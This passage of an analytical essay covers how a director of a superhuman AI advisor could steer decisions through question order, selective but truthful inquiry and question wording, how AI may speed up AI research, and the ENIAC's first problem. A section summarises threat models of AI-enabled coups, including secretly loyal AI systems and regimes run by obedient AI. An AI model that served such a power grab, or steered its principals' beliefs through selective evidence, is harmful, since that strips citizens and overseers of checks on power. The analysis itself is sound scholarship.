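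A chair who openly orders the questions in their own favour may face little punishment from colleagues. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment with committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some committees, a chair controlled the order and arranged it in their own favour. Members still traded votes to pass the early proposals. They punished chairs only weakly, apparently because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. A board that occasionally puts another minister's question near the top of the queue may therefore remain free to order the rest as it likes.

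### Stopping at a convenient moment

In all these models the voters know what they want, and the setter controls only the options or their order. A director of an AI advisor also influences what ministers believe, and so which option they want. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) works out how much a person can gain by influencing beliefs without keeping any secrets. In its model, a "leader" gathers evidence at no cost, and everyone sees each piece as soon as it arrives. After each piece the leader decides whether to look for another. When the leader stops, a second person, the decision-maker, acts on what they both know. The paper's examples include a committee chair who decides when to call a vote and a newspaper that decides when to bring its reporters home.

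The imaginary board is such a leader. Suppose the cabinet thinks there is a 1/2 chance that a rival intends to use its submarines. The cabinet can buy a large anti-submarine programme, keep the present defences, or cut the navy and spend the money elsewhere. The board wants the programme whether or not the threat is real, and strongly opposes cutting the navy.

| Cabinet's choice | Value to the cabinet if the threat is real | Value to the cabinet if it is not | Value to the board |
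|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the programme | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep present defences | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cut the navy | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Keeping the present defences is the safe choice, worth 1 to the cabinet whether or not the threat is real. Buying the programme is worth 1.5 times the probability that the threat is real, so the cabinet buys if it thinks that probability is at least 2/3. Likewise, it cuts the navy if the probability is below 1/3. Brocas and Carrillo write π for the belief at which the decision-maker takes the leader's preferred action, which is 2/3 here. A correct bold choice, meaning buying when the threat is real or cutting when it isn't, is worth 1/π, or 1.5.

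The board does best to stop asking questions once the cabinet's belief reaches 2/3, because the cabinet will then buy the programme and another question could only change its mind. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the board keeps asking, since it can always stop before the cabinet would cut the navy. If the belief drops to 1/3, stopping would secure the present defences, worth 0.25 to the board, but continuing is worth 0.5 on average because it gives an even chance of climbing back to 2/3. The board therefore continues until the belief reaches 2/3 or everyone is practically certain that there is no threat.

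Before an honest inquiry begins, nobody can expect it to move their belief in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. The average of the possible final beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must therefore equal the starting belief, p. In this inquiry the final belief can only be π or zero. If q is the chance that it is π, and so that the board gets its programme, then q × π + (1 − q) × 0 = p, which gives q = p/π. Brocas and Carrillo reach the same formula through a longer derivation that tracks the running balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence. With p at 1/2 and π at 2/3, the board gets its programme 75% of the time.

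A full inquiry would have led to the programme only when the threat was real, which is 50% of the time. Out of 100 such cabinets, all 50 facing a real threat would buy the programme, and so would 25 of the 50 facing no threat. When they bought, all 75 would reasonably believe there was a 2/3 chance that the threat was real, and it would be real for two-thirds of them.

The cabinet gains a little from the board's questions. Its choices are worth 1.125 on average, compared with 1 if the board had asked nothing and 1.5 if it had asked everything. But if the board valued the present defences more highly, at above 0.5, it would stop at 1/3 as well as at 2/3. The cabinet would then buy the programme half the time and keep the present defences the other half. Its choices would be worth exactly 1 on average, so the advisor's many true answers would have left it no better off than if the board had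 asked nothing.

The cabinet in this model fully understands the board's motives and has read every answer, but it still can't undo the effect. If the board were hiding an answer, the cabinet could assume the worst about it. But when the board has chosen not to ask a question, it doesn't know the answer either, so the cabinet can't infer anything about the submarines from its silence. Refusing to read the board's answers would leave the cabinet worse off, with 1 instead of 1.125.

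Brocas and Carrillo also consider a leader who gathers evidence in private and chooses what to report. The result is the same if the decision-maker can verify the reports and knows what the leader wants, because she assumes that any missing evidence is unfavorable to the leader, who therefore gains nothing by withholding it. Secrecy does help the leader if the leader can forge evidence, if the leader's aims are unclear, or if the decision-maker is naive. Requiring the board to publish all its prompts and answers would therefore prevent some abuses, but the 75% in this example already assumes full publication.

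Two changes to the example would strengthen the board's position. First, if the cabinet starts out thinking the threat is 70% likely, the board asks nothing, and the cabinet buys the programme every time and is wrong in 30% of cases. Second, and less obviously, the board gains if the cabinet cares more about getting the decision right. If a correct bold choice were worth about 1.67 instead of 1.5, the safe choice would be less attractive by comparison, and the cabinet would buy once it thought the threat was 60% likely. The board would then get its programme 83% of the time.

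### What it costs to ask someone else

So far the cabinet has had no other source of information. Brocas and Carrillo also let the decision-maker, here the cabinet, learn the truth without the leader at a cost, c. This cost is measured in the same units as the cabinet's other payoffs, so a cost of 0.25 is a quarter of what the safe choice is worth.

Suppose the board stops at 2/3, as before. Buying the programme on that evidence is worth 1 to the cabinet. Paying 0.25 to learn the truth elsewhere is worth 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so the cabinet would pay, and the board would lose control of the inquiry. To prevent this, the board has to continue until buying immediately is worth as much as asking elsewhere. That happens at a belief of 5/6, since 1.5 × 5/6 is also 1.25. In general, the new stopping point is 1 − πc, and the chance of reaching it is p divided by that.

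| Cost of asking elsewhere | Belief at which the board stops | Cabinet buys the programme | Cabinet buys it when there is no threat | Average value to the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 2/3 | 75% | 50% | 1.125 |
| 0.25 | 5/6 | 60% | 20% | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 14/15 | 54% | 7% | 1.45 |
| 0 | certainty | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |

An outside source does not help if it costs at least half of what the safe choice is worth. At a cost of 0.25, it prevents more than half of the cabinet's mistaken purchases. The board keeps some influence at any cost above zero, but only a little at 0.1.

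The cabinet never uses the outside source in this model, because the board always asks just enough questions to make a second inquiry not worth paying for. An auditor who found that the cabinet had kept a second advisor available for five years without consulting it might well recommend cancelling the contract. Mistaken purchases in the cases with no threat would then rise from 20% to 50%. Brocas and Carrillo point out that this result depends on the board knowing what a second inquiry would cost the cabinet. If the board had to guess, the cabinet would sometimes reopen the inquiry.

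A second source limits the power of whoever chooses the options in much the same way. In the earlier example, the cabinet accepted a budget of 80 billion because its only alternative was 20 billion. Suppose it could get a 50 billion plan from someone else, but the expense and inconvenience of doing so bothered the middle minister as much as overspending by 10 billion. The cabinet would then accept no more than 60 billion from the board.

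In practice, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to getting a second answer. If the safe choice were worth four billion dollars to the country, a cost of 0.25 would be a billion dollars, and even a very large AI inquiry would probably cost far less than that. If money were the only obstacle, a director would have almost no power over a large decision. Delay and secrecy look more serious. A second answer is useless if it arrives after the fleet has sailed, and a cabinet may be unwilling to show its naval intelligence to an ally's advisor. If the best models stay inside the companies that built them, a comparable answer may not be for sale at all, which would put the cost well above 0.5.

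Another limit of the model is that its cabinet knows exactly which fact it is missing. A real cabinet that can easily consult a second advisor still has to think of the question, and it may never think to ask about tuberculosis if every paper it reads concerns submarines. In a case like that, the table probably overstates how much a second advisor would help, and Bachrach and Baratz's account of complaints that never come up for decision is a better guide than Brocas and Carrillo's work.

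### Would a better advisor leave the board with less power?

In the model, the accuracy of the answers makes no difference to the board's power. The formula p/π depends only on the cabinet's starting belief and the belief at which it acts. Brocas and Carrillo explain that more accurate evidence has two effects that cancel out. Each piece is more likely to point towards the truth, but a piece that points the wrong way also shifts beliefs further. Better evidence brings the cabinet's belief to 2/3 or zero sooner, without changing the odds of which it reaches.

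This relies on a simplification that Brocas and Carrillo call "a strong mathematical abuse". They treat evidence as arriving in steps so small that the leader can stop at exactly the belief he wants. In a footnote to an earlier draft, they set aside the case in which a single signal almost settles the matter. That case may be common with a superhuman advisor, so it is worth working out.

Suppose that each answer is right 90% of the time. One favourable answer raises the cabinet's estimate of the probability of a threat from 50% to 90%, far beyond the 2/3 that the board needed, and the board cannot stop at 2/3. The chance of getting the programme falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, and the cabinet buys it in only 11% of the cases with no threat. At 99% accuracy the figures are about 50.5% and 1%. Accuracy therefore protects the cabinet if each answer changes its estimate by a large amount.

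When the answer is perfectly decisive, the board can only choose whether to ask. If it asks, it has an even chance of getting its programme, and otherwise the navy is cut. The board in the example would ask, because an even chance of a payoff of 1 is better than a certain 0.25. A board that valued the present defences at 0.75 would not ask, and the cabinet would keep them without learning whether the threat was real. The cabinet would then lose a third of what full information is worth to it.

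But this assumes that the board must ask the cabinet's own question, "Is the threat real?" A director also chooses the wording. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives a well-known example of how much influence that can restore. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly. An investigation that settled every case would lead to convictions 30% of the time, so the prosecutor chooses one that comes out against every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge correctly concludes that each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts them all.

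The 60% is again p/π, or 0.3 divided by 0.5. The prosecutor achieves it with one well-chosen test, rather than by stopping a long inquiry at the right moment as Brocas and Carrillo's leader does.

The board could do the same with a question the advisor can answer with certainty, perhaps "Could the fleet reach our ports undetected?" Suppose the true answer is yes whenever the threat is real, and in half of the cases when it isn't. The advisor will say yes 75% of the time, the cabinet will correctly raise its estimate of the threat to 2/3, and the board will get its programme as often as it did with weak evidence in small steps. The advisor has been completely accurate about the ports. It could even help the board find a question that works this way. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the board's power only if someone else can insist on the decisive question or afford to ask it elsewhere.

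### Two directors with opposite aims

A country might give each side of an argument its own director. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence, each hoping to sway a decision-maker towards their own side. If evidence becomes more expensive for one, that adversary gathers less and the other gathers more. Neither can simply stop the inquiry when the evidence is in their favour, because the other then has an incentive to continue. But a health ministry with little computing power would have to give up sooner than a well-funded defence ministry.

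They then ran the game in a laboratory, and the participants behaved much as the theory predicted. They gathered more evidence when it was cheap for them and when it was expensive for their opponent. Only 15% of their choices were mistakes. Most participants who made mistakes seemed to ask for too much evidence. The error rate was 39% for gathering evidence when they should have stopped and 8% for stopping when they should have gone on, presumably as shares of the occasions on which each mistake was possible. Participants asked for evidence less and less often around the predicted stopping point, rather than switching sharply from asking to stopping. They showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds.

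The experiment supports the idea that ordinary people can find roughly the right moment to stop without being taught. It also suggests that the figures in the tables above are slightly too favourable to the director, because a board that asks one question too many gives the cabinet a chance to change its mind. It is hard to say how well this carries over to a government board, which would have more at stake than laboratory participants and could ask the advisor when to stop.

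Competition generally weakens this kind of influence. The stopping model was published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), and a University of Southern California news release about it reports that competition makes news outlets release more information and that under certain circumstances the influence vanishes. But the competitors have to want different things, because four boards that all wanted the programme would all be content to stop at 2/3.

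### A cabinet that responds by degrees

The board's power also depends on the cabinet making an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose the cabinet instead spent in proportion to its belief, so that it spent 10 billion if it was certain of the threat and 5 billion if it thought the chance was 1/2. If the board stopped at 2/3, it would get 6.67 billion 75% of the time and nothing otherwise. A full inquiry would get it 10 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, and asking nothing would get it 5 billion for certain. All three average 5 billion. If the board values every extra billion equally, it gains nothing by stopping early, because the choice of questions can't change the cabinet's average belief and the average budget is proportional to that belief.

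Any threshold brings the power back. If the cabinet spent in proportion to its belief up to 2/3 and paid the full 10 billion from there on, stopping at 2/3 would get the board 7.5 billion on average. Brocas and Carrillo note in their earlier draft that a leader's influence shrinks as the decision-maker gets more options, but that most real choices fall into a limited number of categories. A health programme can often grow district by district as the evidence comes in, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty or sink a ship has to set a threshold, and a director who knows the threshold can aim for it.

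A cabinet that has to make many such decisions has one more defence. Brocas and Carrillo suggest, as an unproved intuition, that a decision-maker in a long relationship could threaten to take the leader's least favourite action unless he reveals everything. In the example, the cabinet would cut the navy whenever the board stopped before the facts were clear. If the cabinet carried out the threat at a belief of 2/3, it would lose 0.5 on that decision. If the board then stopped cutting inquiries short, the cabinet would gain 0.375 on each later decision and be ahead after two. The threat works only if the cabinet can tell an inquiry that the board cut short from one that had run out of useful questions. That may be difficult when the only expert on what remains to be asked is the board's own advisor.

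## How early questions shape later ones

A cabinet that stops trusting the board can appoint a new one, but the new directors will inherit the effects of the old board's questions. They will know a lot about what the old board asked about and little about the rest. Some technologies will work far better than others because the old board gave them a head start. In the worst case, the new directors will have been appointed by people who used the old board's answers to take power. Any of these effects could lead the new directors to ask questions they would not otherwise have chosen, but some are much harder to escape than others.

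### A trial run for the successor

*Preemptive Policy Experimentation* (Callander and Hummel, 2014) models an office-holder who knows that a successor with different aims will soon take over. Because she can't bind him with a contract or a law, she can influence him only by trying a policy during her term and letting him see how it turned out. She may run an experiment that she would never have run if her hold on power had been secure.

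The model represents how policies lead to outcomes as a line on a graph, with policies along the bottom and outcomes up the side. Both politicians know one point on the line, the outcome of the present policy, and they know that the line rises on average from left to right. But its exact path is random and follows Brownian motion, which is like a random walk with tiny steps. The politicians can therefore predict the result of a policy close to the present one fairly well, but their uncertainty grows with distance. Trying a policy adds a second known point and makes the results of similar policies easier to predict.

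Suppose a president directs the advisor herself, and the policy is the navy's patrol rules. The outcome is how aggressively the fleet behaves, measured on a numerical scale. She wants −2.5, which the present rules produce, and her successor wants +2.5. Each president's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. Changing the rules by one unit raises the outcome by one on average, with a variance of four.

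If the president leaves the rules alone, the successor changes them by three units under Callander and Hummel's formulas. He expects an outcome of 0.5, well short of the 2.5 he wants, but goes no further because every additional unit adds risk. The change cuts his expected loss from 25 to 16, and the president's expected loss is 21.

Suppose that before leaving she changes the rules by a quarter of a unit in the opposite direction, away from what he wants. The expected outcome is −2.75, but there is about a 10.6% chance that it will be above −1.5. If it is, the successor will keep her new rules. They are still far from his ideal, but he knows what they do, and he prefers a certain loss of less than 16 to a gamble with an expected loss of 16. Otherwise he ignores her trial and changes the rules by three units, as he had planned. On average, the trial increases the president's loss by 1.06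 during her own term and reduces it by about 1.97 during his. She therefore runs it, although the old rules suited her perfectly and the trial probably won't change what he does.

The first politician can also gain from a failed experiment. Callander and Hummel's *Supplement to "Preemptive Policy Experimentation"* (2014) shows that when the two politicians disagree less, she does better to try something in her successor's direction and hope that it goes badly. If their ideals are four units apart instead of five, her best trial is about a third of a unit in his direction. That trial has roughly a one in eight chance of going badly enough that he returns to the present rules, which she likes best.

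These experiments happen only when the disagreement is moderate. With the numbers above, a successor whose ideal is less than two units from hers would leave the rules alone, so she has nothing to prevent. If their ideals are more than about six units apart, a small trial is too unlikely to change his mind and a large one would harm her too much. *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs* (Millner, Ollivier and Simon, 2014) describes a related motive. In its model, politicians all care about the voters' welfare but disagree about which policies will achieve it. An incumbent distorts policy to produce evidence that will narrow this disagreement, and so avoids facing an opponent with very different views.

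A director could ask the advisor a question instead of running the trial. The president could find out what a quarter-unit change would do without sending out any ships under the new rules, so she would probably investigate more policies than she could try in practice. But the successor could ask questions just as easily. In the example, he settled for −1.5 only because he didn't know what a change of three units would do. If he could find that out in an afternoon with the advisor, her result would lose most of its influence on his choice.

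Early knowledge would have a permanent effect only if every later director found it too demanding or too risky to explore other questions. This seems plausible for questions that even a superhuman advisor couldn't settle without a real trial, such as how a rival's admirals would react to new patrols. It seems much less plausible for questions about chemistry, where one curious successor with access to the advisor could undo the effect.

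A real trial can also continue regardless of its results. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, an advocate of policy experiments argues that many are not designed to give a decisive verdict, and that people come to depend on a programme before anyone knows whether it works. If the president's patrols had created a thousand jobs in a marginal constituency, the successor might keep the patrols whatever their effect on the fleet. Asking the advisor a better question wouldn't be enough to end them, because he would have to win an argument with the people who hold those jobs.

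### Leads that grow and leads that shrink

Early answers can also change which later research is worth doing. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, studied this in energy, where scientists can improve either clean or dirty technology. In each period, scientists choose the field in which they expect to earn more, and they build on whatever that field has already achieved. The return to research in field 1, divided by the return in field 2, is

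R = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of what the field produces, L is the number of people working in the field, and A is the field's level of technology in the previous period. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production relies on machines.

The last ratio favours the more advanced field, because a 20% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 20% improvement to a poor one. The price ratio favours the backward field, whose product is scarce and therefore expensive. The ratio of workers can favour either field, depending on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily users switch between the two products. The products are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

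Prices and employment themselves depend on technology. Once Acemoglu and colleagues take this into account, the formula becomes much simpler. If projects in both fields are equally likely to succeed, and leaving out progress made during the current period, it is

R = (A₁/A₂)^((1−α)(ε−1))

With substitutes the exponent is positive, so the field that is ahead offers the better return, attracts more research and extends its lead. With complements the exponent is negative, and research goes to the field that is behind.

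Suppose the imaginary board controls 1,000 AI research agents and wants to guard a strait. Drones and mines are substitutes, since either could do the job. Drones and sonar are complements, because a drone is of little use if nobody can find the submarine. Let α be 1/3, and let ε be 2.5 for drones and mines and 0.25 for drones and sonar. The exponents are then 1 and −0.5. If all the agents work on one field for a year, it improves by 20%. All the fields start at the same level, the board spends the first year on drones, and later boards send the agents to whichever field has the higher return for the next year. The table uses the full formula, which includes progress made during the year.

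| Years since the first choice | Drones' lead over mines | Next year's research on drones instead of mines | Drones' lead over sonar | Next year's research on drones instead of sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 100% | 13% | 39% |
| 3 | 73% | 100% | 8% | 43% |
| 10 | 519% | 100% | 0.5% | 50% |

Suppose the first board to choose questions for a superhuman AI starts with drones. If research on drones competes with research on mines, the questions asked in the first year determine what is studied for the next nine, even though the board could just as well have picked mines. But if drones need sonar, the AI will probably be asked about both, and a decade later hardly anyone could tell which came first.

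A later board that prefers mines can still get them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when two technologies are substitutes, a temporary subsidy is enough, because researchers will stay in the new field without it once that field is ahead. But waiting makes the change more expensive. After one year of drone research, the board would have to raise the return on mine research by more than 20% for two years; after ten years, it would have to raise it by more than 519% for 11 years. The country would also make slower progress in the meantime. Matching the gain from another year of drone research would take two years of work on mines if the board switched after one year, and five if it switched after ten.

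When two technologies are complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on how researchers divide their time between them. A board that wanted far more sonar than drones would have to keep subsidizing sonar.

An early lead becomes permanent only if the fields are substitutes, each benefits little from advances in the other, and the people allocating the research are fairly short-sighted. In the model, a successful scientist gets a patent that lasts for one period, so nobody has a reason to invest in a lagging field for benefits that would come a decade later. A single board directing all the agents could choose to make that investment.

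Spillovers between fields are the most likely thing to prevent lock-in with a general AI advisor. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a better oil rig doesn't help anyone make a better solar panel, although they say their results hold with some spillovers. A system that gets better at reasoning about drones may also get better at reasoning about naval mines. But data, factories and trained crews don't transfer so easily, and a navy that has built 400 drones will ask its next questions about drones.

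### Does AI speed up AI research?

If the director first asks how to build a better advisor, the answer will improve all later answers, including the answer to the next request for a better advisor. The director would gain a lead over other directors in every field at once.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. A rival follows the same schedule six months behind, without help from the leader's models. After a year, the leader has finished one generation and the rival is halfway through its first. After 22 and a half months, the leader has finished four and the rival is still working on its second. The rival is still six months behind, but the two companies now have very different AIs. Without the halving, every generation would take a year and the rival would always be half a generation behind.

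Most recent evidence on whether anything like this is happening comes from the companies themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

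METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then looked at how fast the loss had fallen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of its code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and its training, would have suggested a slowdown.

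It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed an old problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. Loss would then fall steeply without any help from AI, and level off when the backlog ran out.

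Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports the first part of this story by noting that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen text is small.

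Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly moved. The reverse may now be partly true. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no break to match the one in the loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

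The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, because METR had access to the company for its study. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also says METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

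A rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that the company was late in adopting a known method, as the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI assistance. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks much the same on a graph. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, and on that index it apparently hasn't.

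Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's estimate more at face value. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The halving in the example above also assumes compounding, which one doubling can't confirm.

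Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

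The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. The two statements could both be true. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while the pace stayed level, if human research alone would have slowed down. Things may also have changed in a few weeks. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so DeepMind's case still counts against a general speed-up.

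Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much the models help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time with figures OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. The benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The models can still save time, since a researcher can hand over a hundred short tasks a day, but the gap suggests that people still do much of the work of joining those tasks together, including deciding what to try next.

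Progress probably sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI was probably one of the reasons, but nobody has yet shown that each speed-up leads to another one as large. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the process might stall for lack of chips. AI research needs both ideas and chips, and the two seem to be complements more than substitutes. If AI makes ideas easy to produce, chips become the scarce input and each further idea adds less. DeepMind's explanation for Argon fits this, but METR looked for a bottleneck at Anthropic and didn't find one.

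A company's lead would become permanent only if it compounded until rivals could no longer compete and its benefits stayed inside the company. So far, those benefits have spread quickly. Once a company sells a model, rivals can use it for their own research, and they can also hire the company's staff or hear that something worked. Pachocki accepted some of this when he published the loss record, which he said gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. If companies begin to keep their best models for internal use, as some of their employees have discussed, rivals will no longer be able to use those models for research, which is the most important way the benefits spread.

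### When the first question is about power

The discussion so far has assumed that later directors are free to choose their own questions, even if the old board's choices made some of them more attractive. But if the old board started by asking how to gain or keep power, the later questions will come from whoever won, and those people may not want to explore the alternatives or redirect the research.

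Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the underlying argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, whose ability to refuse has been one of the main protections against coups. AI systems that can do the same work make their cooperation less necessary. A small group could then take power if the systems were openly loyal to a leader, if someone had secretly trained them to serve a particular person, or if the group alone had access to much stronger AI than anyone else.

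A director has something close to the third advantage. As long as the advisor is far better than the alternatives, whoever decides what to ask it can get excellent political advice and deny it to opponents. Without staging a coup, a president could ask first for the most effective re-election campaign, or a board could ask how to make itself indispensable to the cabinet.

Directors with good intentions would still be tempted to ask the AI how to gain or keep power, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more of it. A board that wants to end tuberculosis might expect the programme to take eight years, when its own mandate ends in two. It could then see "How do we stay in charge long enough to finish?" as a question about public health. Defence ministers and company founders could reason the same way, so even directors with very different aims are likely to ask about power first.

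There are good reasons to doubt that an advisor alone would be enough, because people still have to carry out its advice. A colonel who would refuse an order to surround parliament can still refuse if a superhuman AI planned the operation. Davidson and colleagues' argument is much stronger for AI that itself runs government offices or controls weapons. An advisor might help bring that about, for instance by designing those systems for its director, but this would take time and other people might notice. The developer might also have trained the advisor to refuse such requests.

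More ordinary advantages could still matter a great deal. An incumbent who gains three percentage points from better advice wins some elections they would otherwise have lost, and then directs the advisor for another term. In a working democracy, this would be path dependence but not lock-in, because the opposition could buy its own advice, the incumbent could mismanage the economy, and term limits would still apply.

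For the effect to be permanent, the winner would have to stop depending on anyone who could refuse to cooperate, and be safe from foreign rivals with advisors of their own. The regime would also have to survive its founder's death. Dictatorships have often struggled with succession, but a ruler with reliable AI systems could leave them instructions to follow indefinitely, and they would not retire or form factions unless something went wrong with them. A single good answer seems unlikely to achieve any of this, but several years of questions could, if each answer gave the director more control over who asked the next one.

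The ways to reverse the effect depend on how early people act. At first, an election, a court, a second advisor controlled by someone else, or officials who refuse to cooperate might be enough. One curious successor could end the old board's hold on knowledge, and a few years of deliberate effort could produce a technology that overtakes the one the board preferred. But a director who had secured power could prevent both by choosing the successor and deciding what the research agents worked on.

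## The first problems given to electronic computers

Electronic computers offer a partial test of how far the first uses of a powerful new tool determine the later ones. The US Army paid for the ENIAC, one of the first programmable electronic computers, to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim in different conditions. But the war ended before it had calculated any tables, and its first real problem was a calculation for a hydrogen bomb.

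### How the bomb came first

The mathematician John von Neumann advised both the Army's ballistics laboratory in Maryland and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Harlow and Metropolis recount in *Computing & Computers* that in early 1945 he raised the idea of using the ENIAC for hydrogen bomb calculations with two Los Alamos physicists, Stanley Frankel and Metropolis himself. They agreed at once, and von Neumann made the arrangements. He argued that this problem would test the machine more thoroughly than a firing table, because it was at least ten times as complex.

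The question came from the physicist Edward Teller, who had been working on a hydrogen bomb design called the "Super" since 1942. Von Neumann found a machine for it, so he came closest to choosing the ENIAC's first problem, although the Army owned the computer and could have refused. It is unclear whether anyone suggested a different first problem. Since von Neumann's argument was about testing the equipment, the Army could agree without deciding whether a hydrogen bomb was the most important thing to study.

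Six women programmed the ENIAC. According to *December 1945*, a short history from the American Physical Society, they first had to learn how the machine worked from diagrams, because they lacked the security clearance to see it. In November the Army let them into the room to help load the Los Alamos problem, but they did not know what the problem was for. The machine's log for 10 December records the first run as "Problem A". When the Army unveiled the ENIAC two months later, it demonstrated a ballistics calculation, so the public, like the programmers, could not object to the choice of first problem.

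### An answer to a simpler question

In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until it ignited. The burning would then spread through a large mass of pure deuterium. Deuterium was cheap, but tritium was so scarce that an active programme would probably have needed a new reactor to make it. The physicists therefore had to find out how much tritium it would take to ignite the fuel and whether the deuterium would keep burning.

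In *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (1974), which he had drafted at the laboratory 20 years earlier, Mark explains that the energy the reaction would create was comparable to the energy it would lose. Leaving out a single source of loss could therefore make a failure look like a success.

The ENIAC's limits forced the physicists to leave out several effects. According to Fitzpatrick's *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, they calculated only the ignition stage, in one dimension, and still used 95% of the machine's control capacity. They ignored the energy that electrons in the hot fuel would lose in collisions with light, and the escape of fast neutrons sideways. Teller later called the second omission the gravest simplification. In effect, they had asked whether a simplified bomb would ignite. The ENIAC may well have answered that question correctly,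 but they needed to know whether a real bomb would ignite.

About 30 scientists met at Los Alamos in April 1946 to discuss the results. Harlow and Metropolis remembered a general view that the results were encouraging, while Anthony Turkevich, who had helped run the calculation, remembered them as unpromising. The conference report concluded that a super-bomb could probably be built and would work. Robert Serber, a physicist who attended, thought this overstated the case. He recalled agreeing on milder wording with Teller and then finding none of the changes in the final version. In Mark's account, most of those working on the problem believed that some design of this kind would work, but knew that proving it would take much more study.

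### The same design in 1950

For the next three years, estimates of how much tritium the Super needed were partly guesswork. In 1947 Teller roughly doubled the 1946 figure. By the autumn of 1949, according to Mark, many people in the discussions thought very small amounts would be enough, although nobody had done the calculation that could have justified this.

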